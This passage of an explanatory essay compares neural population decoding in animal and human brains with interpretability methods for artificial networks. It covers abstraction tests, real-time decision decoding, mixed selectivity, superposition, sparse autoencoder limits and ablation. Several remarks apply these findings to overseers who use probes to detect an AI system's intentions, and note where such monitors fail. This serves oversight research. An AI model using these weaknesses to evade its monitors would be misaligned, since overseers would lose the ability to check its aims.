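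Recordings from mice make that explanation somewhat less likely. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, mice had to combine two cues to decide which way to turn for a reward. In the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, cells carried 86 percent less information about the combination on error trials than on correct trials with the same cues. The error trials were scattered among correct ones and took about as long, so the mice seemed to be engaged in the task.

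### Testing a decoder in new conditions

The standard tool for reading a neural population is a linear decoder, which compares a weighted sum of firing rates with a threshold. It is the neuroscientists' equivalent of a probe, and researchers test it on trials they didn't use for training. *Revisiting Persistent Neuronal Activity During Covert Spatial Attention* (Amengual and Ben Hamed, 2021) reviews an experiment in which researchers trained a decoder on 70 percent of the trials and tested it on the other 30 percent, over many random splits.

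Testing a decoder on held-out trials guards against memorisation of individual trials. But when the training and test sets contain the same kinds of trial, a decoder can succeed without finding anything that the different kinds share. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) used a stricter test, training a decoder on some kinds of trial and testing it on new kinds. They call a variable's representation abstract if the decoder does significantly better on the new kinds than it would if the activity patterns were arranged at random.

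The invented firing rates below show how a code can pass the ordinary test and fail the stricter one. They are for two cells in two contexts, each with and without a reward.

| Kind of trial | Code A: cell 1 | Code A: cell 2 | Code A: sum | Code B: cell 1 | Code B: cell 2 | Code B: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context 1, reward | 6 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Context 2, reward | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
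| Context 1, no reward | 5 | 7 | 12 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Context 2, no reward | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

A decoder trained on all four kinds of trial can read the context from either code by adding the two cells' firing rates, with a threshold of 9 for code A and 8 for code B. Suppose instead that the decoder is trained only on rewarded trials. In code A, only cell 1 differs between contexts on those trials, so the decoder relies on cell 1. It then performs at chance on unrewarded trials, where cell 1 fires at 5 in both contexts. In code B, both cells differ between contexts on rewarded trials, so the decoder uses their sum, which works equally well on unrewarded trials. Neither cell in code B is a context cell, since each can fire at 4 in either context. Each cell mixes context with reward, but the population represents context in a simple and general way.

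In the experiment, two monkeys held down a button and saw one of four familiar pictures. The correct response was to release the button for two of the pictures and to keep holding it for the other two. Correct responses to two of the four pictures earned a reward. After 50 to 70 trials, the rules for all four pictures changed at once without any signal, and they later changed back. Nothing on the screen showed which set of rules, or context, was in force, so the monkeys had to infer it. Once they had experienced the change with one or more pictures, they performed above chance on the pictures they had not yet seen under the new rules, so they had evidently learned that the rules changed together.

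Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 cells in the hippocampus and two frontal areas, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex. The task used four pictures in two contexts, which made eight kinds of trial. These can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. Three of the splits correspond to the context, the reward and the correct action, and many of the others have no obvious meaning. An ordinary decoder could read most of the 35 splits from each area, but very few passed the stricter test. Just before a new picture appeared, the previous trial's context and reward passed in all three areas, but its action passed only in the frontal areas.

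After the picture appeared, the ordinary decoder still read the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90 percent accuracy, but performance on new kinds of trial was at chance. A probe can likewise be accurate on held-out examples yet fail when circumstances change, and an overseer is likely to care most about unfamiliar circumstances.

The researchers saw the same gap in a small artificial network with two hidden layers of 100 units. They trained it to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even and whether it was greater than 4. An ordinary decoder reading the second hidden layer could recover all 35 ways of dividing the digits into two equal groups almost perfectly, but only the two divisions the network had learned to report passed the stricter test. The stricter test therefore identified what this network had been trained to compute, which ordinary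 decoding could not do.

The decoders' performance on new kinds of trial also fell when the monkeys made errors, by 7 to 11 percentage points depending on the area. Bernardi and colleagues contrast this with ordinary decoding of context, which was not significantly related to errors. But ordinary decoding also fell, by 5 to 7 points on average, and in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex the two drops were nearly the same size. The main difference was that the estimates for ordinary decoding were about three times as uncertain, so the recordings cannot show that only the abstract format matters for behaviour.

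Cells tuned to a single variable were rare, and the abstract representations did not depend especially on them. This is good evidence that researchers can use population-level methods to read content that they cannot read with unit-level methods, at least when they already know which variable to look for.

People can form such representations through learning. Courellis, Minxha and colleagues (2024), in *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*, recorded single cells in the hippocampus, amygdala, medial frontal cortex and ventral temporal cortex of neurosurgical patients who were learning a task that required a similar inference. Only the hippocampus represented several task variables in an abstract format at the same time, and it did so only after patients had learned to make the inference. The format was similar whether patients had learned by trial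 and error or from spoken instructions.

In monkeys, the frontal areas also had abstract representations. The monkeys had practised extensively with the same pictures, which might explain the difference, but the two studies also recorded from different parts of the frontal cortex. Either way, an area may hold a variable in a readable form in one animal or at one stage of learning but not another.

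In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) recorded from the hippocampus while people chased virtual prey with a joystick. They found mixed responses to the positions of the player, the prey and a predator, and to the direction of gaze. The human hippocampus also contains concept cells, which are some of the most legible cells on record, so the same region can look legible or mixed depending on what the person is doing and what the experimenter varies.

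A decoder trained at one moment in a trial can also fail at another. Researchers test this by training it on activity from a short window and applying it to the rest of the trial. In the attention experiments that Amengual and Ben Hamed review, prefrontal cells tuned to where the monkey was attending kept a stable code throughout the delay. The code in a parietal area changed continually, so a decoder trained at one moment soon stopped working, even though the information was still present.

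### Reading a decision before the animal acts

The closest biological precedent for detecting a system's intention before it acts is a decoder that reads an animal's choice while the animal is still making it. Averages over many trials are of little use here because the decision may take a different course each time.

*Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex* describes a single-trial decoder trained on forced choices, where only one target was available and the monkey's choice was therefore known. The researchers then applied it to free choices between targets, where it remained highly reliable. Most free choices looked quick and steady, but on some trials the activity first indicated one target and then switched to the other, as if the monkey had changed its mind. An overseer would similarly need a decoder that is trained on cases where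 a system's aim is known and stays reliable when the aim is unknown.

But an apparent change of mind could be noise in the recording. To find out, researchers have to stop the trial at that moment and see what the animal chooses. Peixoto, Verhein and colleagues (2021) did this with two monkeys in *Decoding and perturbing decision states in real time*. The monkeys watched a cloud of moving dots and reached for a target to report whether the dots were drifting left or right. Up to 192 electrodes recorded from the dorsal premotor cortex and the primary motor cortex, two areas that prepare and produce movements. Every 10 milliseconds, a linear decoder turned the last 50 to 100 milliseconds of activity into one number, the decision variable.

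The sign of the decision variable gives the predicted choice, and its size gives the decoder's confidence:

predicted probability of that choice = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−size</sup>)

A size of 0.5 corresponds to a predicted accuracy of about 62 percent, and a size of 3 to about 95 percent. The decoder's actual accuracy rose above chance roughly a quarter of a second after the dots appeared. By the end of the longest presentations, it was 99 percent for one monkey and 98 percent for the other.

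In the first of three experiments, the computer removed the dots as soon as the decision variable reached a preset size, which prompted the monkey to choose at once. The monkeys' choices matched the predicted probabilities to within 2 percentage points on average. The moment-to-moment readings also contained information not available from outside the brain. The motion of the dots alone predicted 74.5 percent of one monkey's choices and 71.5 percent of the other's. Adding the average decision variable for that strength of motion and time in the trial raised this by 2 or 3 points, while adding the reading from the individual trial raised it by more than 10.

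The second experiment stopped the trial after the decision variable had changed sign. The decoder had learned only from choices at the end of trials, without any examples of changes of mind. Even so, the 2,712 sign changes it detected fit the findings of earlier research on changes of mind. They were more common when the motion was weak and early in the trial, and they were more likely to correct a mistake than to cause one. For one monkey, the decoder's confidence was off by an average of 9.3 points on these trials, compared with 1.7 on other trials. That monkey's choices seem to have depended partly on how the decision had developed, which the latest reading of the decision variable could not capture alone.

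For the third experiment, Peixoto and colleagues waited until the decision variable reached a chosen size, then added a fifth of a second of slightly stronger motion to the left or right. These pulses slightly shifted both the decision variable and the choice, but they shifted the decision variable less when it was already large. This would be expected if monkeys stop taking in evidence once they have committed to a choice. Large values also tended to occur later in the trial, which could produce the same pattern, so the researchers analysed the effects of size and time separately. They concluded that monkeys commit when the decision variable reaches a threshold, and that this threshold changes over time.

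These are unusually strong tests of a decoder, because the researchers acted on its readings and checked the consequences. But they changed what the monkeys saw and did not manipulate the recorded cells. The results show that the decision variable predicts the choice, but they don't establish that the neural activity behind it causes the choice. Peixoto and colleagues call the decision variable a proxy for the actual decision state, based on relatively few cells in one part of the brain.

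The task was also much easier for a decoder than oversight would be. The researchers knew the two possible choices in advance and had plenty of recorded choices to train the decoder on.

### Where a decision becomes readable

What researchers can detect also depends on where they record. In *Macaque dorsal premotor cortex exhibits decision-related activity* (2019), Wang, Montanède and colleagues describe a task in which monkeys judged the main colour of a checkerboard and reached for a target of that colour. The targets' colours varied from trial to trial, and the premotor cortex showed signs of the decision only once the monkey knew which movement went with which colour. Someone who monitored only that area would have missed a judgement that the monkey could not yet turn into a movement.

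The prefrontal cortex can hold an abstract judgement before the animal knows which action it will require. Viswanathan, Stein and Nieder (2024), in *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, trained two monkeys to judge whether two displays contained the same number of dots. After a further delay, a coloured cue indicated whether "same" meant releasing a bar or holding it. The researchers pooled 537 cells from different sessions as if they had recorded them together. Towards the end of the second display, a decoder could read "same" or "different" from this pool with almost perfect accuracy. It could not read the coming action, which the monkeys could not yet know.

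Activity in a brain area that prepares movements may reflect something other than the coming action. *Premotor cortex hemodynamic responses primarily reflect perceptual rather than specific motor aspects* (Boucher, Shamma and Boubenec, 2026) reports ultrasound measurements of blood flow in ferrets that had to respond to some sounds and ignore others. When a ferret made a mistake on an easy sound, its premotor activity resembled that of a correct answer. The ferret had probably heard the sound correctly but responded incorrectly. On difficult sounds, premotor activity followed the choice more closely. A monitor trained mostly on cases in which perception and action agree could fail to distinguish them.

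A left-or-right choice is also far from a goal. The task an animal is doing is closer to one. In *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information*, Mouille, Gaillard and colleagues (2025) tried to read the current task from the frontal eye fields, a part of the prefrontal cortex that helps direct gaze and attention. Two monkeys did two attention tasks and one memory task in each session. One direction in the population's activity separated the memory task from the attention tasks, and another separated the two attention tasks from each other. Another component combined the task with the location the monkey had to attend to or remember, so part of the information about location was specific to the task.

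Some differences between the tasks may be incidental. The attention tasks kept markers on the screen and required a hand movement, while the memory task required an eye movement and always came last in the session. The researchers subtracted each trial's starting level of activity, which should remove much of any slow drift during the session but not the effects of the different displays. A classifier for an AI system's goals can have the same problem if its examples of two goals also differ in topic or format.

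In a dissertation on recordings from patients, Courellis (2025) nonetheless reports that the state of context-representing cells in the medial frontal cortex just after an instruction predicted how much switching tasks would reduce the patient's performance.

### Cells that track one variable

Population recordings can make single cells look less informative than they are. Viswanathan and colleagues also examined their 691 cells individually. Of the 117 that responded to the decision, 68 (58 percent) responded to nothing else the researchers tested. Of the cells tuned to the number of dots in the first display, 34 percent responded only to that number, and the share was the same for the second display. So in this task, most of the cells that signalled the abstract decision could be described simply. These 68 cells were about a tenth of all those recorded, enough for someone examining cells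 one at a time to find several.

The description still has to include timing. Different cells carried information at different points in the trial, and the population's code changed as some cells took over from others. A label such as "same or different" would fit one of these cells for only part of the delay.

A more general challenge comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, which is involved in judging value. If cells there mix variables at random, their response patterns should form a continuous spread with no natural groups. In *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*, Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues (2019) instead found distinct groups of cells in rats whose choices depended on both perception and reward value. In an earlier version of the paper, *Categorical representations of decision-variables in orbitofrontal cortex*, they matched the groups to variables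 in a model of the rats' behaviour, such as reward size, decision confidence, and overall value.

Hirokawa and colleagues also identified a group of cells by its wiring. Cells that send their output to the striatum, a deeper region involved in selecting actions, carried a lasting signal of overall value and not of other variables. The researchers propose that frontal cells form a sparse code with many specialised members, and that the region sends different information to different destinations. This is stronger evidence than a list of well-tuned cells, because they defined the group by its wiring and not by its responses. It also suggests that unit-level methods might reveal more if researchers sorted units by where their output goes.

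Similar groups appear in monkeys. Onken, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*, grouped cells once by the similarity of their responses and once by the variable that best explained each cell, then measured how well the two groupings agreed. They concluded that the cells fall into categories, which encode the value of each offer, the choice made and the value of the chosen option. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* reports the same three types of unit in each of 20 artificial networks trained independently on choices between goods.

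Population methods are compatible with evidence that cells fall into categories. Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues (2020), in *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, found separate directions for value and choice in the population activity of this region in monkeys. A population can have readable directions whether its cells are specialised or mixed, so finding them doesn't show which kind of cell produced them. Some conclusions may not depend on which kind it is. Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, had previously mapped decision signals across the layers of this region in mice by assigning one variable to each cell. When they reanalysed the data and let each cell encode several variables, they found that the organisation did not depend on assigning only one.

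Many of the specialised cells may not be as specialised as they look. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022) point out in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* that a cell can appear to respond to only one variable because the experiment varied too few others. They also describe recordings from the parietal cortex of rats in which few cells were tuned purely to the choice or the type of stimulus, and the cells did not form distinct groups. The concern about untested variables applies to the decision cells in the number task, which were tested in only one task. It is less of a problem for the rat orbitofrontal results, because untested variables wouldn't explain why the measured responses form groups, or why cells that project to a particular area carry a particular signal.

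Population decoding can also make a neural code look more distributed than it is. Researchers often estimate how many cells a code requires by decoding from random subsets of increasing size, and accuracy usually rises steadily as the subsets grow. Panzeri, Macke and colleagues (2015) explain in *Neural population coding* that this can happen even when only a few cells are informative, mainly because larger random subsets are more likely to include them. A small, well-chosen subset can then hold nearly all the information. Accurate decoding from the whole population therefore does not show that the code is distributed, and single-cell analysis may be needed to find out.

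*Cognition and the single neuron* (Christensen, Ott and Kepecs, 2022) describes focusing on cell types and focusing on population dynamics as successful approaches that only seem incompatible. One possible way to combine them is to find a variable shared across the population and then ask how each cell depends on it. Genkin and colleagues took this approach in a study of the premotor cortex, summarised in *Shared dynamics, diverse responses* (Musacchio, 2025). They found that cells whose activity followed very different courses during a decision depended in different ways on one evolving decision variable. Such a cell could be interpreted, but only by someone who had first worked out the variable from many cells.

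Populations have an advantage in these experiments partly for a reason specific to brains. Nerve cells fire irregularly, so researchers learn little from a single cell in a tenth of a second, even if it is tuned to the decision alone. Combining many cells averages out some of the noise. In an artificial network, researchers can record every activation exactly. Real-time decoding in monkeys therefore shows that population readings can be accurate, but it is weaker evidence about whether single artificial units would be inadequate.

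It is also not clear that mixing increases steadily towards the areas that make decisions. Vaccari and colleagues cite two comparisons in which prefrontal cells mixed variables more than parietal cells did, which fits the worry about later stages. But *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* (Rentzeperis, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2014) reviews evidence that many cells in the first two visual areas respond to both colour and the orientation of edges. Several of the studies it cites found no tendency for cells selective for one to be less selective for the other. Mixed selectivity is therefore common even at the start of visual processing in the cortex, where the content is simple and no decision has yet formed.

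## Mathematical reasons why units mix meanings

If cells mix variables even in the first visual areas, the cause may be more general than the difficulty of making decisions. One mathematical explanation is that layers have too few units to give every feature its own. Another is that later layers can compute more from mixed units than from pure ones. Both give reasons to expect mixing, but neither clearly implies that it gets worse with depth.

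### Capacity and its price

With 100 units, a local code can name only 100 things, while the number of different sets of five units is

(100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ÷ (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 75,287,520

Each unit belongs to about 3.8 million of these sets, so unless related things share units, no short description could cover what a unit responds to.

This count assumes that the layer represents one thing at a time. When two things with no units in common are present together, ten units are active, and these can be divided into two sets of five in 126 ways. The activity alone doesn't determine which division is right. Psychologists call this the superposition catastrophe.

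A network can reduce the ambiguity by using only some of the sets. Suppose it uses 10,000 of them, chosen at random. If two things are present, ten units are active, and the chance that these include the complete set for some absent thing is about 3 percent. If five things are present, 25 units are active, and about seven absent things would appear to be present. The useful capacity of a layer therefore depends heavily on how many things it has to represent at once.

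Graded activity has the same problem. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it by representing red, green and blue as three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Equal amounts of the three cancel out, so a dark red and a pale salmon are represented by the same point, and white is indistinguishable from black. If no colour may contain more than two of the three primaries, every point stands for exactly one colour. This restriction lets three features fit into two dimensions, but it rules out some combinations.

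### A toy model of superposition

Whether training would find such an arrangement is a separate question. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested this with a network small enough to understand completely. It receives a list of feature values, x, compresses them into a smaller number of dimensions, and tries to reconstruct the list:

x′ = ReLU(W<sup>T</sup>Wx + b)

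The matrix W gives each feature a direction in the compressed layer. Multiplying by W<sup>T</sup> reads each feature back by projecting the layer's activity on that direction. The constants b shift the results, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises the average of

loss = sum over features of importance × (x − x′)²

The researchers chose the sparsity and importance of the features. Sparsity is the probability that a feature is zero on a given input, and importance is how much an error on that feature adds to the loss.

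One such network had to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually active, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, a network never stored more features than it had dimensions.

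The simplest case shows why sparsity matters. Suppose two independent features, each either 0 or 1, have to share a single number. The network can store the first minus the second, reading a positive result as the first feature and a negative result as the second. This fails only when both are present, because they cancel. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the expected error. If each feature is present with probability p, the error is 2p², compared with p for storing one feature and always reading the other as absent. Sharing reduces the error fivefold at p = 0.1 and fiftyfold at p = 0.01, but increases it when p is above 0.5.

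A feature's importance to the training loss affects whether a network represents it at all. When Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity and relative importance of a second feature in a one-dimensional layer, the network either dropped it, stored it in superposition, or gave it the whole dimension, with sharp boundaries between the three outcomes. A feature that matters greatly to an overseer but rarely improves the network's predictions could therefore share directions with other features or be missing altogether.

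Superposition can occur in the toy model, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far the results generalise to real networks. The evidence from large models is more indirect. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) argues that if interference between features causes much of a model's loss, the loss should be inversely proportional to the layer's width. In open language models the fitted exponent was 0.91, close to the predicted 1. Shi and colleagues point out that this analysis treated words as the features and examined only the models' output step, so it doesn't establish what happens in the middle layers.

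### Interference in a wide layer

Real layers have thousands of dimensions, which makes sharing much cheaper. Suppose a layer has 4,096 units and each feature has a random direction of length 1. Projecting the activity on one feature's direction gives

reading = the feature's own value + sum over other active features of (value × overlap)

The overlap between two random directions averages zero, and its square averages 1/4,096. If 50 other features are active, each with a value of 1, their contributions partly cancel and leave noise with a typical size of

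√(50 ÷ 4,096) ≈ 0.11

A present feature therefore reads about 1 and an absent one about 0, with noise of about 0.11 in each case. With a threshold of 0.5, an absent feature would appear present about three times in a million. The noise depends on how many features are active, not on how many the layer stores. If 500 others were active, the noise would rise to 0.35 and an absent feature would appear present about 8 percent of the time.

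The same layer would be nearly unreadable one unit at a time. Each feature's direction has a typical weight of 1/64 on any given unit, so a feature with a value of 1 changes that unit's activity by only about 0.016, while the other 50 features contribute noise of about 0.11. Projecting the whole layer gives the same noise but a signal 64 times stronger. This is the clearest mathematical case for reading many units together, but it assumes that the directions are random with respect to the units, and the rotation experiments on image networks found that training aligns at least some content with single units.

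Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved several results about how many active features a reading of a whole layer can recover, assuming each feature is either on or off and the reader already knows its direction. For a layer of d units storing n features, a readout like the toy model's can, with high probability, identify a random set of active features as large as roughly d ÷ log n. If it has to work for every possible set, the limit falls to roughly √d, even when the directions are spaced as evenly as possible. For 4,096 units and a million features, these formulas give about 300 and 64, ignoring constants that could change both considerably. The lower figure matters more to an overseer worried about unusual combinations of features.

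How well a feature can be recovered also depends on the readout. In the example of two features sharing one number, a weighted sum cannot account for more than half of either feature's variation, however rare the features are, while a readout with a ReLU becomes almost perfect as they get rarer. Most probes are weighted sums, so a low probe score doesn't show that a feature is absent. Shi and colleagues review a more general result. If up to k features are active at once, a single linear readout that works for every combination needs a layer whose width grows almost as fast as k². A method that searches for the smallest set of features consistent with the activity needs a width that grows only with k.

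SAEs have to find feature directions as well as read them. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived an optimal solution for a simplified SAE without a sparsity penalty, and found that it generally fails to recover the original features. In one of their examples, three features have values of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first has a dimension to itself, and the other two point in opposite directions along a second dimension, where they mostly cancel. The SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so it ranks the strongest feature second and misses the third. Cui and colleagues could guarantee full recovery only for features so rare that almost never more than one is active at a time. Language models are unlikely to meet that condition, since researchers often allow an SAE dozens of active features per token.

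### Mixing without a shortage of units

Mixed units don't prove superposition, because rotating a layer's activity can also produce them. If two features each have their own unit, rotating the activity by 45 degrees makes both units respond to both features. This isn't superposition, because the features' directions are still at right angles, and rotating back would restore two legible units.

Training can also mix meanings in a unit by accident. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and others on small networks with enough units for every feature. Random starting weights sometimes favoured the same unit for two features, and training that rewarded sparse activity kept both features on that unit. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) summarises this mixing as stable but unnecessary for good performance. For such reasons, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability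 for AI safety, warns against inferring superposition from polysemantic neurons alone.

Gupta and Kumar suggest that units in the final stage of ResNet-50, an image network, respond to more things because deeper layers use superposition to pack complex concepts into fewer neurons. But that stage has twice as many channels as the one before it. A shortage of units would get worse there only if the number of features more than doubled, and their index doesn't measure the number of features.

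### Why a later layer benefits from mixing

The other argument for mixing concerns what a later unit can compute from a weighted sum and a threshold, and it would apply even if units were unlimited. Suppose unit A is active when one thing is present, unit B is active when another is, and a later unit should respond when exactly one of the two is present. Logicians call this exclusive or, or XOR.

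| What is present | A | B | A × B | A + B − 2(A × B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

No weighted sum of A and B alone will work. Each weight would have to exceed the threshold, because the unit should respond when either thing is present alone. The threshold can't be negative, because the unit should not respond when neither is present. The sum of the two weights therefore exceeds the threshold, and the unit responds wrongly when both things are present. Including a third unit that adds A and B doesn't help, because the result is still a weighted sum of A and B. Including a unit that responds to their product solves the problem, as the last column shows.

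A linear readout of two pure units can produce 14 of the 16 ways of assigning yes or no to the four cases, and XOR is one of the two exceptions. With three pure units it can produce 104 of 256 assignments, and with four only 1,882 of 65,536, or about 3 percent. Rentzeperis and colleagues explain the benefit of nonlinear mixing in terms of dimensionality. The number of distinctions a linear readout can make grows exponentially with the dimensionality of the activity. Rigotti and colleagues found that dimensionality in the prefrontal cortex was high when monkeys performed correctly. Even a layer of randomly connected units can raise the dimensionality of a code made of pure units.

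The product unit in the table has mixed selectivity but is easy to interpret, because it responds when both things are present. Units become harder to interpret when there are too many combinations to give each its own unit. A thousand features, for example, form 499,500 pairs. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues in which each unit receives input from a random subset of the features and becomes active when at least two of them are present. A later layer detects a particular pair by averaging all the units connected to both members. This works if few features are active at once, but each unit can only be described accurately as responding to any two of a long, arbitrary list of features.

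Training doesn't always find codes of this kind. In another experiment that Shi and colleagues review, a network with 50 hidden units had to apply the same simple operation to each of 100 features. When trained with the usual squared error, the network handled half of the features and ignored the rest. When the researchers used the fourth power of the error instead, which penalises large errors more heavily, it handled all of them imperfectly. Each feature then used five to seven units, and each unit served 10 to 12 features. With the same task and number of units, whether the units were mixed depended on the loss.

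### The cost to generalisation

Product units also make it harder for a readout to generalize to new circumstances. Suppose we train a readout to detect the first thing using only cases in which the second is present. Unit A and the product unit then both change from 0 to 1 when the first thing appears. A simple method would give them equal weight and put the threshold at 1, halfway between the two totals, 0 and 2. When the second thing is absent, the product unit stays at 0, so the first thing produces a total of exactly 1, and any noise decides the answer. If the product unit responded twice as strongly as unit A, the same method would miss the first thing every time the second was absent.

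In the extreme case, a code has a separate unit for each of the four combinations. A readout can then make every possible distinction, but training it on two of the combinations teaches it nothing about the others. This trade-off is behind Bernardi and colleagues' test of decoders on new kinds of trial.

Mixing can also make the original variables harder to recover. Shi and colleagues cite a model by Orhan and Ma in which estimates of two stimuli lost more accuracy when cells mixed the stimuli than when the cells' responses were half as strong. The result applies to cells that average the two stimuli and to a restricted class of readouts, so it doesn't rule out accurate recovery from other kinds of mixture.

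Brains may mix variables for reasons other than flexible computation. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) studied networks that must keep energy use low and whose activity can't be negative. They derived exact conditions under which each unit in the best solution carries a single variable, and found that the range of combinations in which variables occur matters more than whether the variables are statistically independent. They used this to explain why cells in some recordings from the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, mix location with reward, while cells in other recordings keep the two separate. On this account, mixing depends on the data as well as the task. If an AI system had an intention that arose only in certain kinds of conversation, its units might mix the intention with the topic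 even if they had ample capacity to separate them.

### Whether mixing should increase with depth

Each layer can combine the features of the layer before, so the number of possible features grows very quickly while the width of a transformer's layers stays the same. Combinations are also rarer than their parts. If two independent features each occur on 1 percent of inputs, they occur together on 0.01 percent. In the example of two features sharing one number, that would raise the benefit of sharing from fiftyfold to five-thousandfold. If deeper layers hold more features, and rarer ones, they should use more superposition, and their units should be harder to label.

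But a network doesn't have to keep every feature it could compute. A layer that discards spelling details as it builds up meaning may hold no more features than the one before. The network may also drop rare features because they contribute little to the loss. In toy models with 1,000 features of unequal frequency, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* reports that more frequent features were better represented and that most features were either almost fully represented or almost absent. Computing features is also harder than storing them. For certain families of logical tasks, Shi and colleagues report a proof that a layer of m units can compute at most about m² ÷ log m new features, although the number it can store grows exponentially with m. This limit is still far above m, so units can still mix many features.

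Training a classifier on labels can reduce the number of dimensions its last layer uses. When training continues after the classifier has stopped making errors on its training examples, the last layer's activity often becomes nearly identical for all inputs of the same class, and the average activities of different classes become separated by equal angles. This is called neural collapse. According to *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026), the activity in collapsed layers occupies one dimension fewer than the number of classes. A layer of 2,048 units that distinguishes 1,000 classes in this way uses only 999 dimensions, so it has more than enough units.

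Collapse alone doesn't make units interpretable, because rotating the layer would keep the equal angles but mix the classes in every unit. The nonlinearity can determine which arrangement training finds. ReLU acts on each unit separately, which encourages features to line up with units rather than with other directions. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) proves that in small networks with easily separated classes, the average activity patterns of different classes end up at right angles. Since ReLU activity can't be negative, two such patterns are at right angles only if no unit is active in both. Each unit therefore responds to at most one class in the training data.

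The result is different for other nonlinearities. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, analysed very wide networks trained to sort inputs into three classes. With ReLU, three units each came to represent one class, and the rest carried little information about the task. With a smooth S-shaped function, large groups of units responded to the same two classes. In both cases the code became sharper in later layers, so depth could make units more legible or more consistently mixed. The researchers note that they trained with a form of regularisation that is uncommon in practice. For networks with several layers and many classes, *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* states that it is still unclear whether collapse is the optimal solution, even in a simplified model.

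In image networks, measured legibility rises through most of the depth but drops in the last tenth, which only partly fits this prediction. The drop doesn't directly contradict it, because the averages leave out each network's last layer, where collapse should be strongest. Language models are a clearer exception. They choose among sometimes 100,000 or more words and word fragments but usually have only a few thousand dimensions, so even their final answers can't each have their own dimension. Their residual stream also has no nonlinearity that acts on each element separately. Elhage and colleagues argue that there is therefore no reason to expect its individual elements to be meaningful at any depth. The neurons inside the layers do have such a nonlinearity, but it's the same in every layer, so it doesn't predict a trend by itself.

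Plaut and McClelland argue that networks learn denser codes for systematic tasks, in which similar inputs need similar outputs, because overlapping patterns help them generalise. Irregular tasks lead to sparser codes, because overlap causes interference. Recognising faces is irregular, since two people who look alike may have nothing else in common. If later stages deal more with such arbitrary links, their codes should be sparser. However, the few things that activate each unit may be unrelated, which would make the units harder to interpret. A unit that responds to one pattern normally responds to similar ones, but Plaut and McClelland note that this tendency is weaker in irregular tasks, where larger weights have to override the similarity.

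The need to represent several things at once could also favour selective units, because it brings back the superposition catastrophe. In 2014 Bowers and colleagues trained a recurrent network to hold several words in memory over the same set of units. It learned units that responded to single letters or words, and more of them when it had to hold more words. In a later conference abstract, *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models*, Bowers reports that artificial networks learn highly selective units under several conditions. A transformer faces less of this pressure because it keeps a separate residual stream for each position in the text, but each stream still has to carry many features at once.

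The theories therefore don't predict a single trend in mixing with depth. The amount of mixing in each layer depends on how many features are active together, how rare they are, and how the units' nonlinearity acts on them. Researchers can't yet count the features in a trained model directly, because they don't know what the true features are. The number an SAE finds depends partly on the size and sparsity they choose for it.

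## What happens when units are removed or stimulated

A unit's responses, whether mixed or pure, don't show how much the network depends on it. A unit may be essential even if nobody can describe it, or have no effect on the output even if it is easy to interpret. Researchers can find out which by ablating or stimulating the unit.

### Decodable and used information

Suppose a network labels a picture a ski resort when this score exceeds 2.5:

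score = 2A + 0B + C

Units A and B are both 1 when the picture contains snow and 0 when it doesn't. Unit C is 1 for unrelated things, including mountains, tents and striped cloth. A picture of snowy mountains scores 3. Switching off A lowers the score to 1 and switching off C lowers it to 2, so the network needs both units to recognise the picture. Switching off B changes nothing because its weight is zero, even though B is easy to interpret and a probe could use it to detect snow without error.

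The same gap exists in real systems. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that researchers can decode an object's category from much of the human visual system, but that only some of those signals predict how people categorise the object. Language models also encode linguistic properties that their training task didn't require.

In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) compared decoding with ablation in four image networks. For each class of picture, they sorted a layer's units into 16 equal groups by how strongly the units preferred that class and how active they were in general. They trained a probe on each group to detect the class. Separately, they switched off each group and counted how many places the right answer fell in the network's ranking of 1,000 classes. Removing one group in AlexNet's third layer pushed "bookcase" down by nearly 300 places.

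Probes worked well on units that strongly preferred the class and on units that strongly preferred other classes, but removing the latter had no effect on recognition of the class. Removing groups of units that both preferred the class and were highly active did the most damage.

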